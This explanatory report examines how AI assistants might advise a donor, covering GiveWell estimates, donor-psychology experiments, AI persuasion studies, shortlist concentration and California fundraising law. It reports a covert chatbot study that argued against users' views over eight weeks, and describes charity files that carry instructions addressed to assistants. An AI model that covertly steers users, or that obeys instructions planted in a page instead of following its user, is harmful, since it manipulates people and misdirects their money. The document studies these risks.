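The complaint about justice is harder to answer with better data. The formula adds up benefits without accounting for who has been wronged, who is worst off or whose duty it was to help. In Ituri, insecurity lowered the estimate because more nets would go missing, so helping people in a dangerous place was rated slightly less cost-effective. Under the age weights, preventing the death of someone over 80 counts for less than a tenth as much as preventing the death of a five-year-old. GiveWell replies that it never recommends a grant on the calculation alone, and it did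 fund nets in Ituri.

Choosing by cost-effectiveness can also direct donations to people whom others neglect. Maddox notes that American officials have signalled less interest in HIV prevention for sex workers and for men who have sex with men, who may be the groups where prevention achieves most. But justice and efficiency agree here partly by luck. If those groups were very expensive to reach, choosing by cost-effectiveness would send the money elsewhere, and a donor who believes those groups have a special claim would have good reason to disagree with that choice.

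Others object that people far away decide what poor communities need. GiveWell's main reply is the survey behind its weights, which the research organisation IDinsight carried out. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that 1,820 people on low incomes took part and that they valued preventing deaths more than earlier estimates had assumed. The survey is evidence of local values, but it has limits. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* says many respondents resisted putting a price on life, and a substantial share chose to save one more life however many people would have received cash instead. GiveWell commissioned further studies in 2025. A survey about lives and incomes also can't show whether a village would rather have a well or whether its clinic has staff. For the DRC grant, GiveWell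 will pay for extra campaigns in some provinces only if the national malaria programme agrees, so local officials can reject the campaigns but don't make the initial choice of what to fund.

Finally, the model may be wrong. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (2025), an update on a search by GiveWell staff for flaws in their own work, lists among GiveWell's mistakes a failure to account for people who would have got the same help elsewhere. GiveDirectly's programme had served as the benchmark for years before new research tripled or quadrupled its estimated value. An evaluator that funds whatever scores highest will also tend to pick programmes it has overrated, because errors can raise a score as easily as merit can.

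GiveWell now checks some of its predictions against results. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes a comparison of nearby households on either side of provincial borders, where only one province had recently received nets. Recent campaigns had reduced malaria infections and child deaths, broadly as GiveWell had predicted. This is much stronger support than another review of the same trials would be, though it covers one programme in one country. Even for this grant, GiveWell's estimates range from 5.4 to 20.8 times the benchmark, and the low end is below the minimum of 6.

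These criticisms give a donor good reason to distrust small differences between charities, but less reason to distrust large ones. If one programme is estimated to avert a death for about $5,000 and another, equally well studied, for $100,000, most of the errors described here would have to favour the cheaper programme for the ranking to be wrong.

### Giving a figure in conversation

An assistant that states a figure should say what it counts, who estimated it and when, and how wide the plausible range is. Whether to bring up a figure unasked is a separate question, and so is whether figures change what people give. But once the user has asked what $500 would do for malaria, the assistant could say:

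GiveWell estimates that the grants it directed to the Against Malaria Foundation in 2022–2024 saved one life for about every $5,500. Its estimates for different places have ranged from roughly $3,000 to $8,000. So a $500 donation, which would pay for about 80 nets, might have roughly a one-in-eleven chance of saving a life, though the chance could easily be one in six or one in sixteen.

The date matters because a model may have learned an old number. GiveWell (2021) gave $4,500 as the average for funding it directed in 2020, and that page is still online. If the assistant can search, it should look for the current version. Otherwise, it should say that its figure may be out of date.

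GiveWell rounds the cost per life saved up to the nearest $500 because it doesn't think its models can reliably detect smaller differences. An assistant that reports $5,487, or ranks vitamin A above malaria medicine because $3,500 is less than $4,000, claims more precision than GiveWell does. GiveWell also warns that the charity with the lowest average cost per life saved is not necessarily the best place for the next donation.

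If no estimate exists, the assistant should say so, because language models can produce a convincing cost per outcome for almost any charity, and users can't easily tell an invented figure from a researched one. The assistant should also offer what the charity does report. A food bank, for example, may publish the number of meals it served, which is useful but doesn't show how many people would otherwise have gone hungry.

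There is no such figure for the girl's treatment either. If the user asks how her page compares with malaria nets, the assistant could reply, "I can't give you a comparable number for this girl. I'd need to know her chances with and without the treatment, and whether the family would raise the money without your donation. I can give you researchers' estimates for the nets, but you'd still have to decide how much her recovery should matter to you."

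## How donors respond to effectiveness information

Even if the assistant tells the user what malaria nets achieve, she may still give all $500 to the girl's page. In experiments, facts about results have helped people choose between similar charities, but they have had much less influence on people who already preferred another cause, and they haven't reliably increased giving. Conversations with an AI that tries to raise money have had a much bigger effect, though researchers have only tested this with very small sums.

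### How much donors think charities differ

Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow (2020), in *The many obstacles to effective giving*, studied why people rarely choose the charities that do the most good per dollar. Their participants had mistaken beliefs about disaster relief, overhead and the difference between local and foreign charities, and didn't know which charities were most effective. Many also lacked the motivation to give effectively. Caviola and colleagues concluded that people consistently choose effective charities only when they have both the right information and the motivation to use it.

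In further experiments, Caviola's team measured one mistaken belief more closely. They asked 168 Americans to imagine two charities that help the world's poorest people, one with the highest cost-effectiveness and one with average cost-effectiveness. Participants estimated how much money the average charity would need to save as many lives as the best charity could with $1,000. The median answer was $1,500, a ratio of 1.5. Two other versions of the question gave ratios of 1.6 and 2. The researchers then asked other groups versions of the question.

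| Who answered | Number of people | Median ratio of best charity to average |
|---|---|---|
| Americans recruited online | 168 | 1.5 to 2 |
| Students in Oxford | 200 | 2 |
| Effective altruists | 861 | 50 |
| Experts on global poverty | 45 | 100 |

The experts' figure is only an opinion. The researchers recruited 78 people, but 33 either didn't finish or said they weren't experts. The question also left "average" undefined, and the researchers warned the experts that the question might be too vague. The *Supplementary Information for Donors Vastly Underestimate Differences in Charities' Effectiveness* reports that experts who rated their own expertise more highly did not give significantly different answers. Still, three-quarters of the experts put the ratio at 14 or more, while three-quarters of the Americans put it at about 4 or less, so ordinary donors probably do underestimate the difference,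 even if the true ratio is well below 100.

The Americans also greatly underestimated the cost of saving a life. Their median guess for the best charity was $100, compared with GiveWell's current estimates of $3,500 to $5,500 for its top charities. An honest answer may therefore disappoint a donor who expected her $500 to save five lives. She may learn that her choice of charity matters more than she thought, but also that her donation has about a one-in-eleven chance of saving one life.

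### When donors use a comparison

To see whether correcting the belief changes choices, Caviola's team asked 423 Americans to allocate an imaginary $100 between two charities. Both gave medicine to people in an African town who were at risk from a mosquito-borne infection, but one was the most cost-effective and the other was average. Participants could give everything to the better charity or split the money 60–40 in its favour. When they read that the best charities were 1.5 times as effective as average ones, 38.0% gave everything to the better charity. When they read that the best were 100 times as effective, 55.6% did. When they were given no ratio, 37.3% did, so they seem to have assumed the difference was small.

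This is good evidence that a ratio can change a choice between two near-identical charities. It can't show whether the information increases giving, because participants couldn't keep the money. Results were mixed when the charities worked on different causes. Of the people who read about the hundredfold difference, 44% still gave $40 to the less effective charity.

Comparing charities seems to help donors use effectiveness information. *The evaluability bias in charitable giving* (Caviola et al., 2014) found that people based their donations on cost-effectiveness when they saw two charities side by side. When people see only one charity, they have trouble judging whether its cost per life saved is high or low, so they give more weight to something easier to evaluate, such as its overhead ratio. A user who hears only that bed nets save a life for about $5,500 may not know whether that is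 a good result.

But donors don't always choose the most effective charity, even when the figures are easy to compare. Jonathan Berman, Alixandra Barasch and colleagues (2018) found that people picked the most effective option more often when investing for themselves than when donating. Many donors chose a less effective charity because they preferred its cause. Participants relied on results more when allocating aid on behalf of an organisation, which suggests that people see their own giving as partly a matter of taste.

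A donor who supports cancer research because her mother died of cancer may already know that another charity saves more lives, so telling her again would not correct a mistake. But if she is choosing between two cancer charities, evidence about their results could help her do what she already wants. Comparisons within a cause are therefore useful to more donors than comparisons between causes.

Donors also like to divide their money among charities. Jonathan Baron and Ewa Szymanska (2011) found that people making hypothetical choices often split a donation even when giving it all to the more efficient charity would have helped more people. Mannix Chan and Gilad Feldman later repeated the experiments and found broadly the same tendencies. Feldman's earlier attempts to replicate the identifiable-victim effect had failed, which suggests that some findings about donors' habits are more reliable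 than others. A small donation rarely changes how much good the next dollar does, so a donor who only wants to help as many people as possible has little reason to split it.

Information may matter most when donors know little about a charity. The economist Baris Yoruk compared charities just above and just below the cut-offs for Charity Navigator's star ratings. *The Effect of Effectiveness* (Karlan and Wood, 2014) reports his finding that an extra star increased donations by 19.5% for relatively unknown charities and had no effect for better-known ones. However, the stars mostly reflected finances and governance, so the result shows that donors respond to a trusted rating but doesn't show whether they respond to evidence of impact.

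### A mail experiment with real donors

Karlan and Wood tested how evidence of impact affects real donations. They worked with Freedom from Hunger, an American charity that supported small loans and business training for poor women abroad. In June 2007 and October 2008, the charity sent 34,673 fundraising letters to 21,643 past donors. Some letters contained a story about one woman, such as Sebastiana, a widow in the Andes with nine children. In others, a passage about scientific research replaced part of the emotional text. In 2008, the charity told these recipients that women in Peru who were offered the programme had 16% higher profits than those who were not, and that the finding came from a randomised trial.

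On average, the research made no detectable difference. The share of people who gave fell by 0.4 percentage points and the average gift rose by $1.92, but both changes could easily be due to chance. Karlan and Wood then looked separately at people who had given within the past year, because these donors were more likely to open the letter.

| Donors who had given within the past year | Average gift | Change with research | Share who gave | Change with research |
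|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past gifts of $100 or more | $92.17 | +$12.98 | 32.8% | +2.2 points |
| Smaller past gifts | $9.17 | −$0.81 | 27.5% | −1.4 points |

Large donors gave about 14% more in response to the research, while small donors became slightly less likely to give. Karlan and Wood explain this with a model in which the satisfaction a person gets from a gift of size *g* is:

**β × A(γg) + (1 − β) × e × W(g)**

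The first half is altruism. *A* is the value the donor places on the good her gift does, which depends on the size of the gift and how effective she thinks the charity is (*γ*). *β* is the weight she puts on altruism. The second half is warm glow, the pleasure of giving itself. *W* jumps from 0 to 1 once the gift passes a modest threshold and then stays there, and *e* measures how emotionally connected she feels to the charity. Scientific evidence may raise *γ* but lower *e*. A donor with a high *β* then gives more, while one with a low *β* gives the same or stops. Donors with a high *β* also give larger gifts in this model, because giving more does more good but adds no warm glow past the threshold.

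The model fits the data, but the evidence is weak. Of the four changes in the table, only the $12.98 change is statistically significant at the 5% level. Among all the donors, there was no detectable difference between how large and small givers responded. The published version, Karlan and Wood (2017), describes large donors as more likely to give after reading about research, as does *Donor Response to Aid Effectiveness in a Direct Mail Fundraising Experiment*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. But the estimated increase was 2.2 points, barely larger than its standard error of 1.9 points.

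Past gifts are also a rough measure of motive. Large donors may be richer or better educated, and Karlan and Wood could adjust for this only with averages for each postal area. The charity also sent large donors its letters by first-class post in closed envelopes, so large donors may have read them more carefully. Neither point easily explains why small donors gave less. However, the research text replaced warmer material, including a scene of Sebastiana's son running up to hug her, and small donors may have given less mainly because that material was missing rather than because they disliked the research.

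This result is not enough reason for an assistant to give evidence to large donors and stories to small ones. The letters included evidence that one programme worked, but not its cost per outcome or a comparison with another charity. The researchers also counted only gifts to Freedom from Hunger, so a donor who lost interest could have given the money elsewhere. The user's $500 would make her a large donor by the study's definition, but an assistant can infer little from that about why she wants to help the girl.

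### Splitting the gift

In Karlan and Wood's model, a donor gets the same warm glow from giving $250 as from giving $500, provided both amounts pass the threshold. She could therefore give half the money to a charity she loves and use the rest to do as much good as possible. Lucius Caviola and the psychologist Joshua Greene tested a similar idea in experiments published in 2023. When participants could split a donation between a favourite charity and a highly effective one, the effective charities received 76% more than when participants couldn't split it.

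Letting donors split a gift between a favorite charity and a highly effective one can raise more for the effective charity, even if some people who would have given it everything choose the split instead. For example, suppose 100 people each have $100 and 20 choose the effective charity, which gets $2,000. If an even split is available, perhaps only 10 still give it everything, but 50 choose the split. The charity then gets $3,500, or 75% more. Caviola and Greene suggest that splitting works because many donors want both to support a cause that means something to them and to have a large effect.

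Giving Multiplier, a donation platform launched in November 2020, lets donors divide a gift as they choose between their favourite charity and one from a list of about ten that evaluators rate highly. The list covers extreme poverty, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The platform adds matching money at a rate that rises with the share given to the charity on the list. For instance, if the rate were 10% for an even split and 16% for giving that charity four-fifths, a $500 gift would attract $50 or $80 respectively. The matching money comes from other donors who want to encourage effective giving.

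By June 2026, more than 5,600 people had used Giving Multiplier to make over 12,000 donations worth more than $6.4 million. The average donation was about $530, close to our user's $500. But the total includes gifts to favourite charities, and it doesn't show what the donors would have done without the platform. The people who fund the matching might also have given some of that money to effective charities anyway, so an assistant should not describe a match as extra money for charity unless it has evidence of that.

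The user could not simply enter the girl's page as her favourite charity, because a family's fundraiser is not a charity. She could still divide the money herself. Using GiveWell's averages for the Against Malaria Foundation, the options would look like this:

| To the girl's page | To malaria nets | Nets paid for | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $0 | 0 | 0 |
| $400 | $100 | about 17 | one fifty-fifth |
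| $250 | $250 | about 42 | one twenty-second |
| $0 | $500 | about 83 | one-eleventh |

The table leaves out what the girl gains because nobody has estimated it. Her family would usually lose only the amount the user redirects. But if the hospital requires full payment before treating her, giving half of the last $500 could achieve very little.

Whether a split makes sense depends on what the user wants. If she wants to help this girl, suggesting an even split would halve what the girl gets. The lesson on identifiable victims in Small and colleagues' experiment had a similar effect, although with a split the other half would still reach someone. If she only wants to save as many lives as possible, she has no special reason to give to the page. A split suits someone who has both aims, and many people do. The assistant could tell a user who sounds torn, "You don't have to choose. You could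 give part of the $500 to her page and part to a charity that protects many children, in whatever proportion you like." It is better not to suggest a proportion first, since she may take it as the correct answer.

### How strongly AI can move donors

The experiments described so far gave people a fact or an extra option. An assistant can also answer objections, adapt to the donor and keep the conversation going. Recent studies show that this can strongly influence people when a developer or researcher tells the assistant to persuade them.

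*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The canvassers came from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each of 2,888 participants had a typed conversation with a canvasser, with Claude or, in the control group, with an AI that discussed an unrelated topic. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. The fundraising chats typically lasted ten minutes, and afterwards participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

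People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more than the control group, and people who had talked to Claude gave 21.3p more. Claude made people more likely to give something and increased the amount donors gave. But when the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested AI fundraising for a wider range of organisations, from the Woodland Trust to Refugee Action. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models argued for a petition and the organisation behind it. In the first, people who talked to the persuasive AI (the persuasion group) gave the organisation about 8p more of their bonus than the control group did. Participants could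 also redirect money they had raised for the organisation to GiveWell, and the persuasion group was 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it with the organisation. In the second, participants chose between the organisation, GiveWell and neither, and the persuasion group was 6.1 points more likely to choose the organisation.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of amplifying. A few minutes of one-sided conversation made people less willing to move their money to an alternative later. If a crowdfunding site's assistant praises the girl's page before mentioning other ways to help, the user may no longer consider them on equal terms.

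AI has a much smaller advantage in short written appeals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed Americans six social-media posts for cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people the rest. In the first experiment, with 658 participants, each AI post received 14.2% of the bonus on average and each human post 12.7%. In the second, with 642, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. The human writers were behavioural scientists and students in the first experiment and members of the public in the second, so neither experiment compared the AI with professional fundraisers.

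Political persuasion offers the best evidence on covert influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used in everyday life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, although a more sensitive measure of opinion detected a very small effect. The open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

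| What the AI did | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for donations in a ten-minute chat | An unrelated chat | 21.3p more of a £1 bonus |
| Asked for donations in a ten-minute chat | Professional canvassers | 14.7p more of a £1 bonus |
| Wrote posts for charities | Posts by academics and students | 0.15 cents more of a 10-cent bonus, per post |
| Wrote posts for charities | Posts by members of the public | 0.28 cents more of a 10-cent bonus, per post |
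| Argued openly about basic income, once | An unrelated chat | 21 points of support |
| Argued covertly about basic income, for eight weeks | An ordinary chatbot | 1 point of support |

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what each experiment compared. Caffier and colleagues compared AI appeals with human appeals and had no group that saw no appeal, so their figures show only how much better the AI appeals did than the human ones. All six posts also competed for the same 10 cents. In contrast, the 21.3p in the Save the Children experiment measures the whole effect of being asked by an AI.

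Conversation also lets an AI write more. In their separate experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while champion debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An AI that has to fit its appeal into 280 characters loses the same advantage. The canvassers may also have been at a disadvantage because they had to type.

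Speed and volume may not explain the donations. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving people facts about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Asking people to plan when and how they would act, or leading them from small commitments to larger ones, worked better. Combining all the techniques worked best, raising signatures by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for facts about the issue. People who already agree with a cause may need encouragement to act more than another argument for it.

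The covert chatbot had little effect partly because it rarely brought up basic income. Velez and colleagues report that it mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations and that 40% of that group never saw it do so. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even people who received the arguments changed their views much less than people in the open conversation. They were also slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

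A donor who asks where to give removes the first of these obstacles, because she has raised the subject herself. She also wants a detailed answer and may be about to donate. An assistant could quietly favour one charity in every such conversation without awkwardly changing the topic. None of these experiments tested that situation, so the 1-point result offers only weak reassurance about hidden bias in charity advice.

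The large effects also don't carry over directly to the user's $500. Participants were giving away small sums that researchers had just handed them, so an AI that can move 21p of a £1 bonus wouldn't necessarily move $106 of her savings. Participants in the fundraising chats didn't know they were talking to an AI, whereas the user does. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, reviewed studies in which readers learned that an AI had written a text. This often made the text less persuasive, but not always.

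### Advising without fundraising

An adviser who gives only facts can still influence the user. In the Save the Children experiment, the researchers told Claude to give people concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, as an assistant informing a user would. But Claude's goal was to get people to give to a single charity. An adviser also has to include facts that count against an option, and stop when the user has what she needs.

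Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the groups in their experiments on opinions, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner was making things up. A user who receives 30 statistics about malaria nets may be more convinced than one who receives three, without understanding the choice any better. The assistant should give a few figures and let the user ask for more.

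Some techniques that work well for fundraisers are inappropriate for an assistant advising someone who is still deciding. It shouldn't ask the user to imagine how she would feel if she didn't give, or get her to agree that she is a generous person before mentioning a charity. Once she has made up her mind, the assistant can help her plan. If she has decided to give $250 to the girl's page on payday, helping her set a reminder carries out her choice.

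An adviser also shouldn't measure its success by the money raised, as a fundraiser can, because it may have done its job well even if the user keeps her $500.

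## Building a shortlist and carrying out the gift

If a user wants to help sick children in general, the assistant has to name some charities, and naming them will probably bring them more money. Trials on donation websites have found that recommending a charity, or moving it up a list, changes where people give, and that donors hardly notice the effect of the order. An assistant that makes shortlists for millions of people therefore needs a good reason for each charity it includes.

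### Being recommended

ideas42's *Closing the Funding Gap in Philanthropy* describes two pilots that the behavioural-science organisation designed and ran with the charity evaluator Charity Navigator in the 2023 and 2024 giving seasons. In one, visitors to Charity Navigator's website from Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi saw pop-ups suggesting short lists of local charities that had little funding. The recommended charities were 165% more likely to receive donations through the site, and the total they received rose by 253%. Charity Navigator has since made such recommendations a regular part of its site.

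The pop-ups probably helped these charities, but it's hard to know how much. ideas42 doesn't report the starting total, the number of gifts or a comparison group of visitors who saw no pop-up. A rise of 253% could mean $1,000 became $3,530 or $100,000 became $353,000. The starting total may well have been low, since Charity Navigator's *A Closer Look at How Charitable Giving is Failing the South* puts the average gift to a Louisiana charity through its site at $72, compared with $118 nationally. Many Americans also give at the end of the year, so some of the increase might have happened anyway.

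The percentages are also inconsistent. In a second account, ideas42 says that donations to the recommended charities rose by 165% and the average gift by 65%. Together, those increases would raise the total by 337%, not 253%.

The other pilot emailed recommendations to people who had just made a donation. The recommended charities had annual revenue under $2 million, three or four stars, and founders who were people of colour serving their own communities. Contributions to them rose by 20%, according to ideas42's *3 Tips for Making It Easier to Choose a Charity*. That is a much smaller effect, and it also lacks a published baseline.

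*Using AI to Redirect Donor Support to Smaller Organizations* (Alegria and Barnett, 2026) reports a better-designed experiment, run in autumn 2024 by Giving Compass, which has an AI search tool for donors and employs both authors. The researchers gave 291 American donors $50 each to donate to a charity they had never supported. They randomly assigned the donors to choose the charity with the Giving Compass tool or with Google and whatever else they normally used.

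Alegria adds in *The Search Algorithm Decides Which Nonprofits Survive* that people who used the tool were 79% more likely to give in their own city. The charities they chose had roughly a fifth of the net assets of those the other group chose. The tool changed where the money went, but both groups donated at almost the same rate and in the same amounts.

Alegria attributes the result to what donors could see rather than to anyone telling them what to do. But the tool also showed prompts beneath its search results, some of which encouraged people to explore local organisations. The tool increased local giving, but that doesn't show that the money did more good. Many donors want to give locally, and the prompts may have helped them. Our user wants to help sick children wherever they are, so the same prompts might lead her away from her aim.

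### The order of the list

Changing the order of a list can matter more than adding information to it. Mota, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Desiderata for Online Altruism*, built a working copy of DonorsChoose, a site where American teachers ask for classroom supplies. They gave 150 people a virtual $100 each to donate to real projects. Participants kept one cent for every virtual dollar they didn't give, and the researchers passed on the donations at the same rate.

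| What donors saw | Share of donations going to the poorest schools | Total given |
|---|---|---|
| The usual order, most urgent projects first | 18% | $3,885 |
| The usual order, with each school's poverty level shown | 52% | $4,385 |
| Projects from the poorest schools first | 82% | $4,295 |

Projects from the poorest schools made up about 56% of those available, so the usual order left them with far less than their share. Only 3% to 4% of people changed the order. Afterwards, 57% of those who had seen the poverty labels said school poverty influenced their choice, compared with 32% of those who had seen the usual site. Among people who saw the poorest schools first, the figure was close to that for the usual site, even though their donations had changed the most.

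A label informs donors by giving them a reason they can accept or reject, whereas a new default order can steer their choices without their knowing why. The experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of being seen at all, because few people browse far down a long list. The two are even harder to separate in a chat, where users can't scroll down to charities the assistant left off its shortlist.

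*Screen Set Size and Charitable Giving* (Hilmy, Lim and Riyanto, 2026) tested the effect of position more directly, using real donations. The researchers worked with Bagirata, an Indonesian site that let people send money to workers who had lost income in the pandemic. The site selected and ordered beneficiaries at random, and those in the middle of the screen received fewer gifts than those near the start or end.

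The researchers also varied how many people appeared on each screen. Over 2,405 visits, donors made an average of 0.59 gifts when they saw eight people at a time, 0.42 when they saw ten and 0.46 when they saw three. The difference between three and ten was too small to rule out chance. Visitors who saw three at a time asked for new names more often but still saw fewer people overall, so an assistant that names only a few charities should make it easy to ask for others.

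Small differences in merit can produce large differences in attention. *Fair ranking* (2022) gives the example of four workers on a job site whose estimated suitability ranges from 0.92 to 0.89. The top two receive four times as much attention as the bottom two, because employers look mostly at the top of the list. *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation* (2021) raises a similar concern about Kiva, a microlending site, where unequal recommendations could lead to unequal funding for borrowers. Because no single list can avoid this problem, *Equity of Attention* (2018) proposes sharing attention fairly over a series of rankings, so that similar candidates take turns at the top.

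### When everyone gets the same three names

Suppose 1,000 donors ask an assistant where to give $100 each. If all of them see the same three charities and divide their gifts evenly, each charity gets about $33,300. If the assistant instead draws three charities for each donor from a pool of 30 qualified ones, each of the 30 gets about $3,300.

Economists measure this kind of concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

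**H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

Here *s₁* is the first charity's share of the money, and so on. The index is 1 if one charity receives everything and 1/*n* if *n* charities receive equal amounts. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally funded charities that would produce the same concentration.

| What the 1,000 donors see | How the money divides | Herfindahl index | Equivalent number of charities |
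|---|---|---|---|
| The same three names | One-third each | 0.333 | 3 |
| The same three names, always in the same order | 60%, 25% and 15% | 0.445 | 2.2 |
| One fixed name and two drawn from 29 others | Half to the fixed name, the rest evenly | 0.259 | 3.9 |
| Three names drawn from 30 | Evenly among all 30 | 0.033 | 30 |

The third row of these invented divisions shows why rotating only some of the names may achieve little. Thirty charities receive money, but concentration is only slightly lower than with three, because one famous charity appears on every list and receives half the money.

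A high index isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose the best three of the 30 charities avert a death for $5,000 and the other 27 for $10,000. Giving the $100,000 to the best three averts 20 deaths, while spreading it evenly across all 30 averts 11. An assistant that spread the money just to be fair to charities would let nine more people die. Donors presumably care much more about those nine people than about how many charities get a share.

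The argument for concentrating donations is much weaker if the estimates are too uncertain to show which charities are better. Spreading the money then does as much good on average, and it limits the damage if one estimate is badly wrong. It also gives less familiar charities a chance to build a record. Concentration is even harder to defend if the charities were chosen because they are well known, as they probably were when assistants answered a question about African non-profits by listing the largest.

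The total amount of money an assistant directs to each charity matters too. If a million donors followed the same advice, the three charities would share $100 million. The Against Malaria Foundation could use its third because its funding gap is so large, but a children's hospice that spends $500,000 a year could not. An assistant can't work out these totals from one conversation, so its developer needs to track how often it recommends each charity.

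An assistant can reasonably set a standard first, then rotate its suggestions among the charities that meet it and can use more money. If the evidence clearly favours one charity, the assistant should keep suggesting it. Language models are bad at choosing at random and tend to repeat familiar names, so ordinary software should make the random selection. If the assistant shows three of about 30 charities that met the standard, it should say so, or the user may assume those three are the only good ones.

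### Writing for assistants and paying for attention

Charities have an interest in getting onto these lists, and companies now sell them help. Fundraise Up's *Agentic Giving* explains that assistants usually can't read donation forms, because a form loads its contents in the visitor's browser. Fundraise Up therefore generates a plain-text file for each participating charity to link to from its homepage. The file lists descriptions, suggested amounts and donation links for up to 25 fundraising campaigns. If a charity has more than 25 and doesn't choose among them, the file includes those with the most donations in the past 30 days, so popular campaigns become easier for assistants to find.

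Making a page readable is helpful, especially for a small charity that can't afford a web team. But the file contains the charity's own descriptions and no fundraising totals or other results, so it's a poor basis for comparing charities. It also includes an instruction for assistants to send a donor to the charity's general giving page if none of its campaigns covers what she describes. This stops the assistant from inventing a programme, but the donor might be better off with a different charity. An assistant should treat text like this as information from the charity and take its instructions from the user.

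Fundraise Up doesn't promise that any assistant will recommend its customers. Other pages written for AI systems may still influence recommendations, as the weak website behind some of ChatGPT's answers in January suggests. The best defence is for the assistant to require evidence from someone other than the charity before shortlisting it. A charity's own page can establish what it does and how to donate, but a well-organised page is little evidence that the charity's work succeeds.

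Heather Mansfield's *How to Claim Your Nonprofit's Business Profile on ChatGPT* (Nonprofit Tech for Good, 2026) describes an OpenAI service that lets organisations claim and verify a ChatGPT profile, see how often ChatGPT mentions them, connect an advertising account and create agents that answer questions about their work. Mansfield expects verification to make ChatGPT more likely to mention a charity, but she offers no evidence. Verification confirms only that the right organisation controls the profile, so an assistant shouldn't treat it as evidence that the charity does good work.

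Early advertisers paid an average of $3 to $9 per click on ChatGPT advertisements, Mansfield reports, though nobody has published a figure for charities. If 1.6% of the people who clicked gave, the average rate in M+R's study, each gift would cost a charity about $190 to $560. If they gave as rarely as other visitors from AI tools, each would cost $1,500 to $4,500. The average gift from those visitors is only about $250, so advertising would mostly suit charities that can wait for repeat donations.

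Users can fairly easily discount a labelled advertisement beside an answer. A paid place within the answer would be much worse, because the user has asked for the assistant's judgement and would take the charity's inclusion as part of it. A fee that a company earns on each completed gift would also be a problem, because it would give the assistant a reason to prefer charities that use that company. Neither kind of payment should affect which charities appear or in what order.

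### Answers from one evaluator

An assistant can avoid much of this pressure by ignoring the open web. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance's chatbot, AskGive, answers donors' questions using only the Alliance's charity reports, tips on giving and other material. The Alliance's *How We Built AskGive* says that thousands of donors and charities tried the tool over a year of testing and that links to sources appear below each answer.

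| | AskGive | A general assistant that searches the web |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its facts | One evaluator's material | Training data and whatever the search returns |
| How it judges charities | The Alliance's published standards | Often unstated |
| Ease of checking | Sources below every answer | Varies with the answer |
| Charities it can discuss | Those the Alliance covers | Almost any |
| Main weakness | It inherits the evaluator's limits | Fame and well-written pages can influence it |

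AskGive is a good choice for someone who wants to know whether a national charity is well run. It's less suitable for our user's question about sick children, because the Alliance's standards don't compare how many children each donation helps. The charities themselves supply much of the data, although the Alliance reviews it. If every donor used AskGive, one evaluator's mistakes would affect them all.

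Other search tools have their own biases. Charity Navigator now uses Giving Compass's search engine, which matches meanings as well as words but prioritizes matches in a charity's name. A donor who types "malaria" might therefore see the Against Malaria Foundation before an equally good charity whose name doesn't mention the disease. A general assistant can reduce these biases by using several evaluators and telling the user which one supplied each fact.

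### What the law requires

California has especially detailed rules for online fundraising. Counsel Stack's *§ 12599.9* reproduces the main statute, which applies to anyone who offers Californians an internet service that "performs, permits, or otherwise enables acts of solicitation". One example it gives is a service that lists or names charities its users can donate to. The rules exempt charities that raise money only for themselves on their own sites, and companies that supply only technical services such as payment processing.

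The statute doesn't mention AI assistants. Naming three charities in answer to a question resembles publishing a newspaper article about where to give, and an assistant's developer could argue that this isn't solicitation. That argument is harder to make if the assistant also collects the donation or a charity pays for the recommendation.

A platform that falls under the rules must register with the state's Attorney General and report every year. Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Regulations* gives the registration fee as $625 a year. The platform can only raise money for charities in good standing with the authorities, and must keep donations separate from its own funds. Before a donor pays, it has to tell her:

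- who legally receives the donation
- why the money might not reach the charity she chose
- the longest it could take to arrive
- what fees the platform keeps or adds
- whether the gift is tax-deductible

The platform generally needs a charity's written consent before using its name to raise money. It doesn't need consent if it uses only basic public information, tells donors the charity hasn't agreed, and removes the charity promptly on request. Regulators raised this kind of concern about consent when they objected to GoFundMe's automatically created pages.

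California amended the rules in September 2026. The new law (GovBuddy, *AB 2221*, 2026) also requires platforms to explain where a donation will go if the chosen charity can't receive it. Officials must send charities written notices and give them time to correct their paperwork before marking them delinquent. Like most California laws, the law should take effect in January 2027, although some parts start in 2028.

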